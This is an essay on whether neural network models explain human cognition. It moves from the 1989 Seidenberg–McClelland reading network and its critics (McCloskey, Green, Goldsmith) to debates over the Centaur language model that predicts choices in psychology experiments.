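English spelling follows patterns, but with many exceptions. A reader who knows "gave" and "save" has to learn separately that "have" doesn't rhyme with them, yet can pronounce "slint" without having seen it before. In the 1980s many psychologists accepted a dual-route theory of how people read aloud, in which they look up exceptions such as "yacht" in a mental dictionary and use rules to pronounce nonwords such as "slint". Coltheart, in *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology*, recalls claiming that no single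 procedure could do both jobs, even in principle.

Seidenberg and McClelland (1989), in *A Distributed, Developmental Model of Word Recognition and Naming*, designed a network to recognise and name written words with one procedure. It had 400 units for the letters of a word, 200 hidden units and 460 units for the sounds. There were 172,000 weights on the connections from letter units to hidden units and from hidden units to sound units (400 × 200 + 200 × 460). More connections ran back to the letter units, because the network also had to reproduce the spelling. No unit stood for a whole word, and nobody programmed any pronunciation rules.

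Seidenberg and McClelland trained the network on 2,897 words, including most of the one-syllable words in English, and presented common words more often than rare ones. The network does not produce speech, so they counted an output as correct if it was closer to the correct pronunciation than to any other that differed from it by one sound. By this standard, the trained network made 77 errors and got about 97 per cent of the words right.

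The network also performed worse on the words that people find hard. Seidenberg and McClelland measured how far its output for each word was from the correct pronunciation, and used this error as a stand-in for the time a person needs to name the word. Errors were larger for words with irregular pronunciations, mainly when the words were rare, and people are also slowest to name rare, irregular words. Early in training, the network's behaviour resembled that of children learning to read. The output of a version trained with fewer hidden units resembled that of many poor readers.

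The network did much worse with made-up words, or nonwords. In 1990 Derek Besner and colleagues tested it on two published lists of them. Skilled readers had pronounced the nonwords acceptably 94 per cent of the time on one list and 89 per cent on the other, while the network did so 59 and 51 per cent of the time. In some conditions it was also far worse than people at telling words from nonwords.

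These failures mattered because Coltheart claimed that no single procedure could read both "yacht" and "slint" as well as people do. A network that mispronounces nearly half of the nonwords does not refute that claim. A machine that read both as well as people do would refute it, even if nobody understood the machine in detail, but would not show that people read in the same way. Coltheart accepts this, and says that experiments with human readers would then have to settle the dispute.

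### McCloskey's argument

Michael McCloskey's *Networks and Theories* (1991) used the reading network as an example in a more general argument. He held that networks of this kind are neither theories nor simulations of theories, though they can help psychologists to develop theories. His reasoning was roughly this:

1. A theory of reading aloud has to say how people get from letters to sounds, and which features of the process are responsible for their successes and mistakes.
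2. The verbal description of the network says that learning stores the patterns of English in the weights. It does not say which patterns the network stored, or how it combines them to pronounce a particular word.
3. The program contains all the missing details. But some features of the program may be essential, while its makers chose others for convenience, and they cannot say which are which or how the essential ones produce the result.
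4. So neither the description nor the program is a theory of reading.
5. A simulation is a simulation *of* a theory. Without a theory that is detailed enough to simulate, the program cannot be one of those either.

An ordinary program shows what McCloskey found missing. Suppose a psychologist thinks that people lengthen a vowel when the word ends in a silent "e", and writes a program that follows this rule. The program pronounces "gave" correctly but wrongly makes "have" rhyme with it. She knows which line caused the mistake, and that the mistake counts against her rule rather than an incidental detail of the program. When the reading network mispronounced a nonword, nobody could immediately say what the mistake counted against.

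In *Computational modeling and elementary process analysis in visual word recognition*, Forster similarly holds that showing a network can do a task is not enough without a detailed theory of how the network does it. This complaint also resembles the one about the simulated voter, whose program contained every relevant neuron but did not mark which ones were relevant.

McCloskey's third step concerns what the makers knew in 1991. If they later found out how it worked, the network could become a simulation of the theory they then wrote down, without any change to its weights. The argument therefore supports only the conclusion that a network is not yet a theory and that its makers have more work to do.

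Coltheart doubts that this work will often succeed. He distinguishes the architecture a modeller designs, such as a network's layers and connections, from the functional architecture that training produces, which is how the network divides up the task. Psychologists want to know about the functional architecture, because whether people read by one route or two is a question about how they divide up the task.

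A network that seems to have one route may have two. In 1993 David Plaut and McClelland built a new reading network with 100 hidden units and checked whether training had set some of them aside for exceptions and left the rest to handle regular spellings. They found no evidence that it had. Coltheart replies that the training words included about 700 exceptions. With only 100 hidden units, the network could not have given each exception its own unit, so a larger network might have divided the task differently. Even a proof of possibility is therefore harder than it first seems, because to refute Coltheart's old claim a network has to read both kinds of string with a single procedure, and somebody has to look inside it to check that it does.

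Coltheart also worries that the random weights a network starts with may determine which of several workable solutions the learning rule finds, and that this may not be the solution people use. He therefore prefers networks that psychologists wire by hand to carry out a theory they already have. That avoids the problem, but the network can never suggest a theory that its maker had not thought of. A modeller could instead train the network many times from different starting weights and see what stays the same.

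### Networks as laboratory animals

McCloskey proposed treating a network as an object of study, much as medical researchers treat an animal model. A researcher may study a rat because it is simpler than a person and because she can do things to it that she could not do to a person. She then uses what she finds to develop a theory about people. A psychologist can likewise remove some of a network's units, retrain it on different words and record every activation, then develop a theory from the results.

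Green objects that researchers can generalise from rats to people only because the two have similar bodies and a shared evolutionary history. Nobody has a comparable reason to think a network resembles a human reader. He adds that running a network is not really an experiment, since the outcome follows from the program as a theorem follows from axioms.

The first objection seems right about conclusions about people drawn directly from networks. The second proves less than Green thinks. Neptune's position followed from Newton's law and the observations of Uranus, but astronomers still learned something when Le Verrier calculated it. McClelland (2009), in *The Place of Modeling in Cognitive Science*, says the purpose of a model is to work out what follows from an idea when this is too hard to do by thought alone.

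McClelland gives an example from his own work in the 1970s. Psychologists then believed that if two changes to a task each slowed people down, and both together slowed them by the sum of the two delays, the changes must affect separate stages of thought, each finishing before the next began. McClelland programmed a series of stages that passed partial results along continuously, and the delays could still add up. So additive delays did not show that the stages were separate in time. He did not have to assume that the program resembled a person, because he was only testing whether a conclusion followed from a premise.

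A psychologist needs more than this to say how people actually think. McClelland himself warns that a good fit to the data never shows that a model is the true explanation.

### Seidenberg's principles

In *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993), Seidenberg replied to critics like McCloskey. He accepted that some researchers use networks only to implement theories they already have, or as a kind of statistical tool. But he thought networks also supply a small set of general principles that apply to many tasks. In his view, theories built from these principles explain behaviour instead of merely describing it.

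Suppose a psychologist measures how long people take to read words aloud and writes down rules that fit the times. In Seidenberg's terms this theory is descriptive, even if it makes new predictions, because the psychologist devised the rules for this one task. An explanatory theory combines principles that researchers have independent reasons to accept with facts specific to the task, such as how English spells its sounds. Like English spellings, most English past tenses follow a pattern ("walked"), but some do not ("went"). If the same principles of learning account for people's mistakes with both, those principles do more than summarise reading times.

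Goldsmith (1998), in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*, collects the claims that Seidenberg found in the reading model. None of them mentions a particular unit or weight:

- People have no mental dictionary with a separate entry for each word.
- One process handles regular words, exceptions and nonwords.
- Parts of words, such as the "-int" in "mint", influence how people pronounce the whole.
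- The effects of how common a word is and how consistent its spelling is are linked.

Seidenberg said that some of these claims came before the modelling, while others emerged from it. The last one shows how such a claim can explain something. Each time the network practises a word, its weights change in ways that help with that word and others with similar spellings and sounds. Practising "mint" and "hint" helps with "tint" but makes "pint" harder. So common words and consistent words both benefit from practice, which comes partly from the word itself and partly from its neighbours.

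In 1996 Plaut, McClelland, Seidenberg and Karalyn Patterson worked out the mathematics for a simplified network, and a toy version is easy to follow. Let a common word get 4 points of support from its own practice and a rare word 1 point. Neighbours that agree with its pronunciation add 1 point, and neighbours that disagree take 1 away. The unit for the correct vowel then turns its total support, *x*, into an activation of 1/(1 + e^−*x*), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. (The points are invented.)

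| | Neighbours agree | Neighbours disagree | Cost of disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common word | 0.99 ("made") | 0.95 ("have") | 0.04 |
| Rare word | 0.88 ("wade") | 0.50 ("pint") | 0.38 |

Disagreeing neighbours take away the same support in both rows, but the common word has been practised so much that its unit is already near the maximum. This is why an irregular pronunciation slows people down mainly when the word is rare. Anyone who follows this reasoning can predict what should happen in untried cases. For example, if a person reads "pint" aloud fifty times a day for a month, its disadvantage should nearly disappear.

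The explanation may still be wrong about people. Supporters of the dual-route theory can explain the same pattern by saying that we find a common word in the mental dictionary before the rules have time to interfere, whereas a rare word takes long enough to find that they do interfere. Psychologists can compare these two theories without interpreting 172,000 weights.

A weakness of principles is that a failed network may not count against them. Seidenberg and McClelland answered Besner and colleagues' results by saying that an adult knows around ten times as many words as they had given the network. This could have been an excuse, but Coltheart and colleagues tested it by writing a program that learned spelling rules from the same words. The program pronounced nearly all the nonwords correctly, so the words contained enough information and the network's failure had another cause.

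The problem lay largely in how the network represented letters and sounds. It coded each letter together with the letters beside it, so what it learned about the "l" in "log" hardly helped it read "glad" or "split". Plaut and McClelland changed the code, kept the single route, and reported that the new network could read both exceptions and nonwords. The earlier low scores were therefore evidence against the code rather than the idea of a single route. McClelland later observed that a poor fit, like a good one, can be due to something other than a model's central ideas. Researchers could identify the cause only by changing one thing at a time.

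### Green's historian

Green is less forgiving than McCloskey about networks that nobody can interpret. In *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, Green starts from the idea that every unobservable thing in a good theory has a specific role. Mendel could not see genes, but each gene in his theory was responsible for a particular trait. In Robert Berwick's computer model of grammar, one rule attaches nouns to noun phrases, and it is justified because the program would produce ungrammatical sentences without it. Green then imagines asking why a trained network contains unit 123. The answer would be "No reason in particular", since the network would probably work as well without it.

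Green also imagines a historian who trains a network to understand revolutions. Its inputs describe the economy, the mood of the population and the political ideas of the time, and its outputs stand for results such as a revolution, a reform or a suppressed revolt. Between them are 72 hidden units, which the historian says encode "a distributed representation of the socio-political situation". The network gives the right outcome for each uprising. Green asks what the historian has learned about revolutions. The historian has not learned that they involve 72 factors of any kind, and he cannot say what made the difference in France in 1789.

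The example is persuasive, but Green describes the network as matching past uprisings, which it might have memorised. With 20 inputs, 72 hidden units and 5 outputs, it would have 1,800 weights (20 × 72 + 72 × 5), far more than the number of uprisings in history. Green similarly suggests that networks may succeed because they have so many adjustable parts. If the historian's network also predicted uprisings that he had kept out of the training, he would have learned that his list of conditions contains enough information to forecast the outcome, but not why the outcome occurred.

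Green concludes that, for now, networks can be serious theories of cognition only if they are literal models of the brain, with units that stand for neurons. Researchers would then have to give up any features of the units that neurons lack. Francis Crick and Chiko Asanuma listed several, including that a typical unit excites some of the units it connects to and inhibits others, which few neurons in the mammalian brain do. Green says that most network researchers avoid claiming that their units are neurons but have not said what else the units might be.

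Green demands that each unit have its own role and that a theory's terms refer to something. The first requirement is too strong. Kinetic theory explains the pressure of a gas by the number of molecules and their average speed, and no particular molecule has its own role. Removing one would make no measurable difference to the pressure, but nobody thinks this makes the theory empty. Green considers a similar comparison with atoms, and replies that we know what atoms are and where we would find them if we could look closely enough. That is a fair point about whether the terms refer to something, but it does not show that each unit needs its own role.

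His remedy also solves only half the problem. If researchers built a network entirely from realistic neurons, we would know what its units stood for but might still have no idea how the network read a word, so McCloskey's objection would apply in full.

### Theories come from scientists

Goldsmith thinks that Green is wrong to look for the theory in the network itself. "Theories are put forward by scientists, not by models", he writes. A researcher uses a network as a tool to develop and test her ideas, and the theory is what she then says in her article. The article will describe how the network as a whole behaves as it learns and processes information, without mentioning unit 123. The theory, like any other, can succeed or fail at accounting for known results and predicting new ones. Goldsmith also denies that it has to describe neurons, since it is about the software of the mind and not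 the hardware.

Goldsmith's view is closer to McCloskey's than it first appears, since both think that the trained network is not itself the theory. Goldsmith is more optimistic about what researchers know. He calls it a caricature to picture a working model when nobody, including its maker, has any idea how it works. Whether he is right depends on the model, and the makers of the one he uses as an example had studied it unusually thoroughly.

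Deep dyslexia is a reading disorder that can follow brain damage. A patient may misread "river" as "ocean", an error of meaning, and "scandal" as "sandals", an error of appearance. Patients who make the first kind of error nearly always make the second too. This is puzzling if one part of the brain identifies letters and another finds meanings, because we would expect damage to one part to cause only one kind of error.

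In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice trained a network to go from the letters of 40 words to their meanings, which they coded as sets of features. When they damaged its connections, it made both kinds of error almost wherever the damage was. But any of the choices they had made in building the network could have caused this.

Two years later Plaut and Shallice investigated those choices. They varied the definition of the task, the number of units and their connections, the training method, and the way they scored the network's answers before and after damage. The mixture of errors hardly changed. In every version, the meanings of familiar words had become stable attractors, and Plaut and Shallice traced the mixture to this.

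When the network reads a word, the activations of its meaning units change until they settle into a stable pattern, called an attractor. They reach the same attractor from any similar pattern, as a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. "Cat" and "cot" look alike, so their letters at first produce similar activations in the meaning units, although their meanings are very different. In an undamaged network, these activations start just inside different bowls, so they move apart as they settle.

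Damage to the connections from the letters changes the network's starting state, and damage among the meaning units changes which starting states lead to which meanings. Either can make the network read "cat" as "cot", because the two words start in similar states, or as "dog", because the states that lead to similar meanings are next to each other. So a single injury can cause confusions both between words that look alike and between words with similar meanings, and we can see this without knowing any of the weights.

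Goldsmith notes that Plaut and Shallice also emphasised that concrete words have richer meanings than abstract ones. Patients with deep dyslexia usually read a concrete word such as "tart" better than an abstract one such as "tact". In the network, concrete words had more features, which supported one another and made stronger attractors. But when Plaut and Shallice severely damaged the connections that maintained the attractors, the network read abstract words better, because they relied less on those connections. Psychologists already knew of one patient with this unusual pattern. The same idea therefore accounts for two opposite results and implies what kind of damage should produce each.

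All the versions had attractors, but they also shared other features, such as learning by small adjustments to their weights, which Plaut and Shallice considered important too. The presence of attractors in every version therefore does not prove that attractors caused the errors. The best evidence for attractors is that we can follow how they would lead to both kinds of error. An experimenter could test this further by building a network that reads the words correctly without attractors and checking whether damage produces a different mixture of errors.

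Even then, she would have explained only the networks' errors. To explain the patients' errors, she would need evidence that their brains settle on meanings in a similar way. Green is right that the resemblance between network and patient does not establish this, and Goldsmith would agree that doing so requires further predictions about patients.

If Hinton and Shallice's network had been the only one, psychologists would have known that one damaged program made mistakes like those of certain patients, but not whether a network with twice as many units would do the same. If a new patient had made only errors of meaning, they would not have known whether this was evidence against the whole approach or against one arbitrary setting. The reading network's trouble with nonwords was at first just as hard to interpret.

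Green's historian could do the same. He could train networks with 50, 72 and 100 hidden units, start each from many different random weights, and change the inputs one at a time. Suppose he found that in every network that predicted new uprisings correctly, high food prices made a revolution more likely only when the army had gone unpaid. He could then search the archives for cities where food prices were high but the soldiers were paid, and check whether those cities avoided revolution. His claim would be about food prices and army pay, so other historians could test it without seeing the network.

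## Does a model that predicts people better than existing theories explain them?

Unlike the reading networks, which each did one job, Centaur predicts what people will choose in psychology experiments on gambling, memory, learning and much else. It is a language model with about 70 billion weights. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) reports that Centaur predicts better than almost all the theories psychologists had designed for particular experiments. But nobody can explain in detail how it arrives at a prediction, and psychologists disagree about whether it has taught them anything about the mind.

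### How Centaur learned to predict choices

The researchers started with 160 experiments whose data were public. They wrote out in English what happened to each participant, including the instructions, what she saw, which key she pressed and what she won or lost. This collection of transcripts, called Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people.

They then further trained Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta had trained to predict the next piece of a text, to predict the participants' choices. This training corrected only its errors on those choices, not on the rest of the transcript. The researchers left Llama's own weights unchanged and added about 100 million new ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the total. Training took about five days on a single processor.

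To test Centaur, the researchers held back data from a tenth of the participants. Before each choice, Centaur receives the transcript so far, including the participant's earlier choices, and gives each possible answer a probability. The researchers took the negative logarithm of the probability Centaur gave the person's actual choice, and averaged this over all the choices. Lower scores are better: a perfect predictor would score 0, and a model that always gave two options equal probability would score 0.69.

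They compared Centaur with Llama as it was before the extra training, and with 14 existing models, most of them short sets of equations for how people perform one kind of task:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
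| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A model that gave the actual choice a probability of 64 per cent every time would score 0.44, and one that gave it 57 per cent would score 0.56. The paper reports that Centaur's average advantage over the cognitive models was 0.13 per choice. Over 100 choices, an advantage of that size means Centaur would give a participant's whole sequence about 440,000 times (e^13) the probability that a cognitive model gave it. Centaur did better than the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them.

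The comparison favoured Centaur in one respect. Psychologists usually fit a cognitive model to each person separately, because some people learn faster or take more risks than others. Here each cognitive model had to use one set of values for everybody. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this puts such models at a disadvantage. Centaur could adjust to each person by reading their earlier choices. When its developers had it predict each response without the earlier ones in two experiments, it did only about as well as the cognitive models. So some of Centaur's advantage may come from picking up each person's habits rather than from capturing how people in general approach the task.

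### New tasks and brain scans

In the two-step task, a participant chooses one of two spaceships. Each flies to its usual planet about 70 per cent of the time and to the other planet otherwise. She then chooses an alien, who may give her treasure. Suppose her ship goes to its less usual planet and she finds treasure there. If she repeats whatever worked, she will take the same ship again. If she plans ahead, she will take the other ship, because it is more likely to return her to that planet. Most people do some of both.

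Psych-101 includes this task with spaceships but not with magic carpets, and Centaur predicted people well in the carpet version too. It also predicted them well when a task with two options gained a third. The cognitive model for that task did hardly better than random guessing, which would score 1.10. On questions from a law school admission test, Centaur clearly did better than Llama after training on other tasks, but there was no cognitive model to compare. Binz and colleagues tried six more experiments unlike those in the training data. Centaur did better than Llama in all six, though one difference could easily be due to chance.

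The researchers also found that people took longer over choices when Centaur's predictions were less certain. A statistical model based on this uncertainty accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in response times, compared with 77 per cent for the cognitive models. This finding is less independent of the main result than it seems, because people are generally slower when a choice is uncertain, so any model that gets the probabilities of their choices right should also predict their response times.

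Ninety-four people had each made 300 choices in the two-step task while in a brain scanner. The researchers recorded Centaur's activations as it processed each transcript, and looked for a weighting of them that predicted the activity in each brain region. Centaur's activations worked better than Llama's, and much better than the quantities in a cognitive model. But the best predictions were for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and participants pressed the buttons with that hand. The researchers say that Centaur's success there may reflect how well it predicts choices. A model that predicted button presses by a quite different method would have the same advantage. In a second comparison, with five people reading sentences, the extra training raised the correlation with brain activity by only 0.007.

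Binz and colleagues do not claim that Centaur is a theory of the mind. They call a model that can predict behaviour in any domain an important step towards a unified theory, and say that the next step is to "translate" Centaur into one. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) say in *Not Even Wrong* that an earlier version of the Centaur paper went further and claimed that Centaur was the first true unified model of human cognition. Even the more modest claim assumes that Centaur contains something worth translating.

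### Where Centaur may be wrong about people

In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues object that nobody has tested Centaur severely, that it lacks the most basic limits of a human mind, and that psychologists would learn little from it even if it behaved like a person. Only the third objection would still hold if Centaur's predictions were perfect.

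A severe test is one that a wrong model would probably fail. Average accuracy over a million choices is not a very severe test, because a model can score well by getting the ordinary cases right. Psychologists often learn more from a particular effect, such as people's tendency to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. A model could predict most of the words people recall and still miss this pattern, which may be the reason for the experiment.

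ArnoldIT (2025) quotes a news report in which Bowers describes his team's tests of Centaur against human limits. Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people can usually remember about seven. In a reaction-time test, the team could prompt it to respond in one millisecond, less time than a signal takes to travel from the brain to the hand. Bowers concludes that we cannot trust Centaur beyond its training data.

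Namazova and colleagues found a problem even with tasks that Centaur had trained on. They distinguish predicting a person's next choice from producing a realistic series of choices without a person to follow. Suppose a participant chooses 100 times between two slot machines. The first pays out 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, but after 50 rounds these rates swap without warning. She plays the first machine for 55 rounds, notices the change and plays the second for the remaining 45. A model that always predicts she will repeat her last choice correctly predicts 98 of her last 99 choices, missing only the switch. But if that model plays by itself, it never switches, so it would win 50 rounds on average, compared with 77 for her.

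When the researchers ran Centaur by itself on a task like this, it switched only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. Llama, which had predicted individual choices less accurately, switched more convincingly. For this task, they compared both models with choices generated by a standard learning equation rather than by people, which makes the result less direct. They also tried the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must discover a sorting rule that changes without warning. Centaur had not trained on this test, and it kept to old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people do.

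Binz and colleagues, who built Centaur, had also run it by itself and reached a different conclusion. In the horizon task, people choose between two slot machines and have either one free choice or six. With six, they more often try the machine that looks worse, because they will have time to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur earned an average reward of 54.12, close to the human average of 52.78, and explored uncertain options about as much as people do. Namazova and colleagues instead looked at how often Centaur chose the better machine on each round. They found no effect of having more choices left, and no improvement over the rounds like the one people show. The reward figures may be compatible with this, since two players can earn the same reward in different ways, but the two teams seem to disagree about whether Centaur explores as people do.

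Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, asked whether Centaur uses the instructions. Xie and Zhu had already found, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, that Centaur still beat the cognitive models when crucial information was removed from the instructions. But Centaur might have inferred the missing information from the rest of the transcript. Liu and Ding therefore took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best and changed the transcripts more drastically. In one version they deleted the instructions, in another they replaced them with an order to always answer J, whatever else the text said, and in a third they deleted everything except the participant's key presses.

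Centaur did worse with all the altered transcripts than with the originals. But it still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks without instructions or with the false ones, and on two tasks with only the key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate her responses.

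The false instruction is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If a participant is told to press J but keeps pressing I, she is evidently ignoring the instruction, and a psychologist who had to predict her next choice would ignore it too. The bare key presses are stronger evidence, because nobody could tell from a string of letters what the task was. If Centaur can beat a cognitive model when given only the key presses, part of its success on those two tasks may have little to do with how people think about them. The result also counts against the cognitive models, which have evidently left out something simple about people's habits.

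### Objections that perfect predictions would not answer

Suppose a better version of Centaur forgot long lists of digits, followed instructions and switched slot machines when people would, so that nobody could distinguish its choices from a person's. Most of the objections so far would no longer apply, but Orr and colleagues would still object. They hold that a theory of cognition has to specify mechanisms in cognitive terms, and that Centaur specifies none. They think it is on the way to a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

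This objection combines the complaint that Centaur may work differently from people with the complaint that nobody can say how it works, which is what McCloskey said about the reading network. Either complaint could be true without the other. Researchers might come to understand Centaur completely and find that it works nothing like a mind, or it might work exactly as people do without anyone being able to tell. The second complaint is about intelligibility, and Craver and de Regt would disagree about how much it matters, as they would about the simulated voter.

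Orr and colleagues also object that the same method could fit almost any regular behaviour, human or not. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but a network trained on creatures with such memories would presumably predict their behaviour well. The method rules out so little that there is good reason not to treat it as a theory of people. Centaur with its present weights rules out more, because it assigns definite probabilities and can be badly wrong, as the 256 digits showed. But if its makers retrain it after every failure, they are like the psychologist who turns the dial after hearing the answer.

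Orr and colleagues add that Centaur has 7,000 weights for every choice in its data, which suggests that it could have memorised them. This is less worrying than it sounds, because Centaur's developers added only about ten new weights per choice and tested it on people whose choices were not in its training data.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, tried to show that accurate predictions are not a sign of human-like mechanisms. They gave five general language models a file about the two-step task, without training them on Psych-101. Each model made 300 decisions, and the researchers repeated each one 150 times to estimate the probability the model gave to the human choice. The estimated scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.58. Centaur had scored 0.51 on the carpet version and the cognitive model 0.61, though the researchers warn that the two sets of scores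 are not strictly comparable.

This result is hard to interpret because the file listed which aliens would give treasure in each round, which participants had to learn by trial and error. When the researchers removed this information, two of the models scored 0.67 and 0.69, which is close to guessing. The experiment therefore shows that a system can match people's choices fairly well by a method that no participant could have used. It doesn't show that an ordinary language model can do what Centaur does, because Centaur isn't given the location of the treasure.

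Their test with brain data has a similar weakness. Three of the models wrote down predicted activity for 14 brain regions, and the patterns across regions correlated with the human pattern at 0.86 to 0.93. But the models' instructions included an example of such a pattern, so they could have done well by copying it every time. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their figures cannot be compared with Centaur's. The test is still a useful warning that a high correlation with brain activity can be easy to get.

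The same paper tries to measure how closely Centaur's workings resemble a person's. It lists four features that existing theories attribute to people doing the two-step task. Centaur gets credit for keeping information available between a choice and its outcome, but not for learning step by step from each reward, explicitly calculating where each ship is likely to go, or having a small memory. Some of these marks are debatable. For example, Centaur's weights stay fixed during a session, but its predictions change as the transcript grows, which is arguably a way of learning from each reward. The marks also assume that the existing theories are right. If people don't plan by calculating where each ship is likely to go, a model that did would get credit for a feature people lack.

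### Explaining by architecture, task and learning rule

The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins think that a network can help to explain the brain even if nobody can summarise its weights. In *Explanatory Models in Neuroscience* (2024), they argue that we make a system intelligible by finding out what its behaviour depends on. A trained network's behaviour depends on its architecture, the task it was trained on and its learning rule, all of which engineers chose and can describe briefly. Evolution and development shape a brain in a partly similar way, by favouring whatever helps an animal do what it needs to do.

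Their argument fits research on vision particularly well. Networks trained to name the objects in photographs contain units that predict how neurons in a monkey's visual system respond to pictures, although nobody trained the networks on neural data. Cao and Yamins think the difficulty of the task helps to explain the resemblance. There are many ways to tell a bright picture from a dark one, but perhaps only a few ways to recognise a dog from any angle and in any light, so two systems that can do this probably use similar methods. If so, the neurons respond as they do because a layered system has to respond in roughly that way to recognise objects. Researchers can test this claim by training the same network on an easier task and checking whether it still resembles the brain.

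It is harder to defend Centaur this way. The vision networks and the monkey's brain share a goal, but Centaur's goal is to predict what participants do, while a participant in the two-step task is trying to find treasure. Centaur therefore resembles people because its makers trained it on human choices, not because it solved the same problem. Cao and Yamins's argument would apply better to a network that was trained only to find treasure and made the same mistakes as people.

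Even a model that performs the same task as people may not explain how they do it. People predict upcoming words as they read, and so do language models. Oh and Linzen (2026) report that as language models have become better at predicting the next word in recent years, they have become worse at explaining how people read. They attribute this to the models' vast training text and superior memory. For example, a model that has seen an obscure phrase may predict its last word, which surprises a human reader and slows her down. Cao and Yamins could reply that a network should share a person's limits as well as her task. That seems right, but researchers would then need to work out which limits matter before they could explain people's behaviour this way.

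### When better predictions cost understanding

In *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (2021), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists often have to trade off prediction against understanding. One of her examples is decoding activity in the motor cortex so that a paralysed person can move a cursor by intending to. In a simple model, each neuron has a preferred direction and fires fastest when the person intends to move that way. To find the intended direction, we add up the preferred directions, giving more weight to the neurons that are firing faster. From this rule we can work out that if many of the neurons that prefer "left" died, the cursor would drift to the right. A trained network may decode the movement more accurately, but it doesn't give us a rule we can use like this.

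Chirimuuta thinks the trade-off makes more sense if a model can provide understanding without being strictly true. Strevens would presumably say that the simple model helps us understand the cortex only to the extent that it is right about the neurons. They could agree that a paralysed patient should choose the network. The trade-off also doesn't seem inevitable, since in one experiment Binz and colleagues built a readable model that predicted people about as well as Centaur did.

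In *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025), Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick say they think large pretrained models can be useful across the brain sciences, but that accurate predictions do not guarantee understanding. Researchers still have to connect the model's computations with the mechanisms behind brain activity and thought. If researchers found units in Centaur whose activations depended on how long ago a participant had last tried an option, they would need to change those activations to see whether Centaur's predictions changed. They would then need to find out by experiment whether people keep track of the same thing.

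Researchers have had a similar argument about language. In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi claimed that large language models are genuine theories of language, and that they refute Chomsky's approach to it. The models learn grammar from text without built-in grammatical rules, and make precise, testable predictions. The linguist Roni Katzir replied that they are poor theories of what speakers know. He objected that people distinguish unlikely sentences from ungrammatical ones, while a language model is built to estimate only how likely a string of words is. "The piano ate my uncle" is grammatical, although it may be less likely to appear in print than a common mistake such as "could of". Katzir also objected that human languages share patterns that the design of these models gives us no reason to expect. This objection would stand even if a model wrote perfect English, because it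 concerns why human languages share those patterns.

### Relying on a model that nobody follows

A psychologist might have good reason to rely on Centaur even if it explains nothing. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that we can trust the results of an opaque computer simulation if the process that produces them is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They describe four sources of evidence for reliability, none of which requires anyone to follow the whole computation. Researchers can check that the program does what its designers intended and agrees with measurements, test whether its results hold up when they vary the assumptions, look at the past successes and failures of similar simulations, and draw on expert judgement.

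Suppose the psychologist plans to simulate a new gambling experiment with Centaur to find out whether it needs 50 participants or 500. The tests on held-out participants are of limited use to her, because they show only that Centaur can predict a real person's next choice. She needs it to simulate whole sessions without a real person, and Namazova and colleagues found such simulations unreliable. Centaur's success with magic carpets is some evidence that it can handle a new version of a familiar task, but the 256 digits are a reason for caution. She would do better to simulate twenty similar experiments whose results she already knows, and count how often Centaur would have led her to choose enough participants.

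If Centaur did well, she could reasonably use it for this purpose, but she would not have shown that people make choices the way it does. Nautilus compares a digital clock with one that has hands. The digital display predicts the position of the hands at any hour, although the two clocks work quite differently. Checking the time more often would only confirm that both are reliable, but we could discover the difference by listening for ticking.

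Psychologists can look for differences of this kind between Centaur and people. When participants have to hold other information in mind during the two-step task, they plan ahead less and rely more on repeating whatever worked. Da Pelo and colleagues cite this as evidence that planning uses the same small memory. If a transcript mentioned the extra information, Centaur might correctly predict that the participant would plan less, especially if it had trained on similar experiments. But Centaur can keep hundreds of digits available, so its prediction would not result from a shortage of memory for planning.

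## Can an opaque model lead to an explanation that people can follow?

Psychologists could use a network like Centaur as a tool for finding a theory, instead of asking whether the network is itself a theory. Galileo used a telescope to discover Jupiter's moons before anyone had a good theory of how telescopes worked. A network could be similarly useful if its successes helped people find an account they could follow.

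### Evidence that links a model to the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that scientists can use a network to understand a phenomenon despite the network's complexity. When they can't, they usually lack evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, a problem she calls "link uncertainty".

Her simplest example is a checkerboard model by the economist Thomas Schelling, who wanted to know whether a city could become segregated through people's own preferences, without racist institutions. He put two kinds of coin on the board and moved any coin if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours were of its own kind. A coin with eight neighbours stays where it is if only three of them match it, but the board still ends up segregated. This showed how segregation *could* arise. Researchers first found evidence that such preferences help to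 cause it in real cities in the 1990s, and that evidence was limited. The model had not changed, but people now had a reason to think it could help them understand those cities. They didn't need to know whether someone had run it with coins or on a computer.

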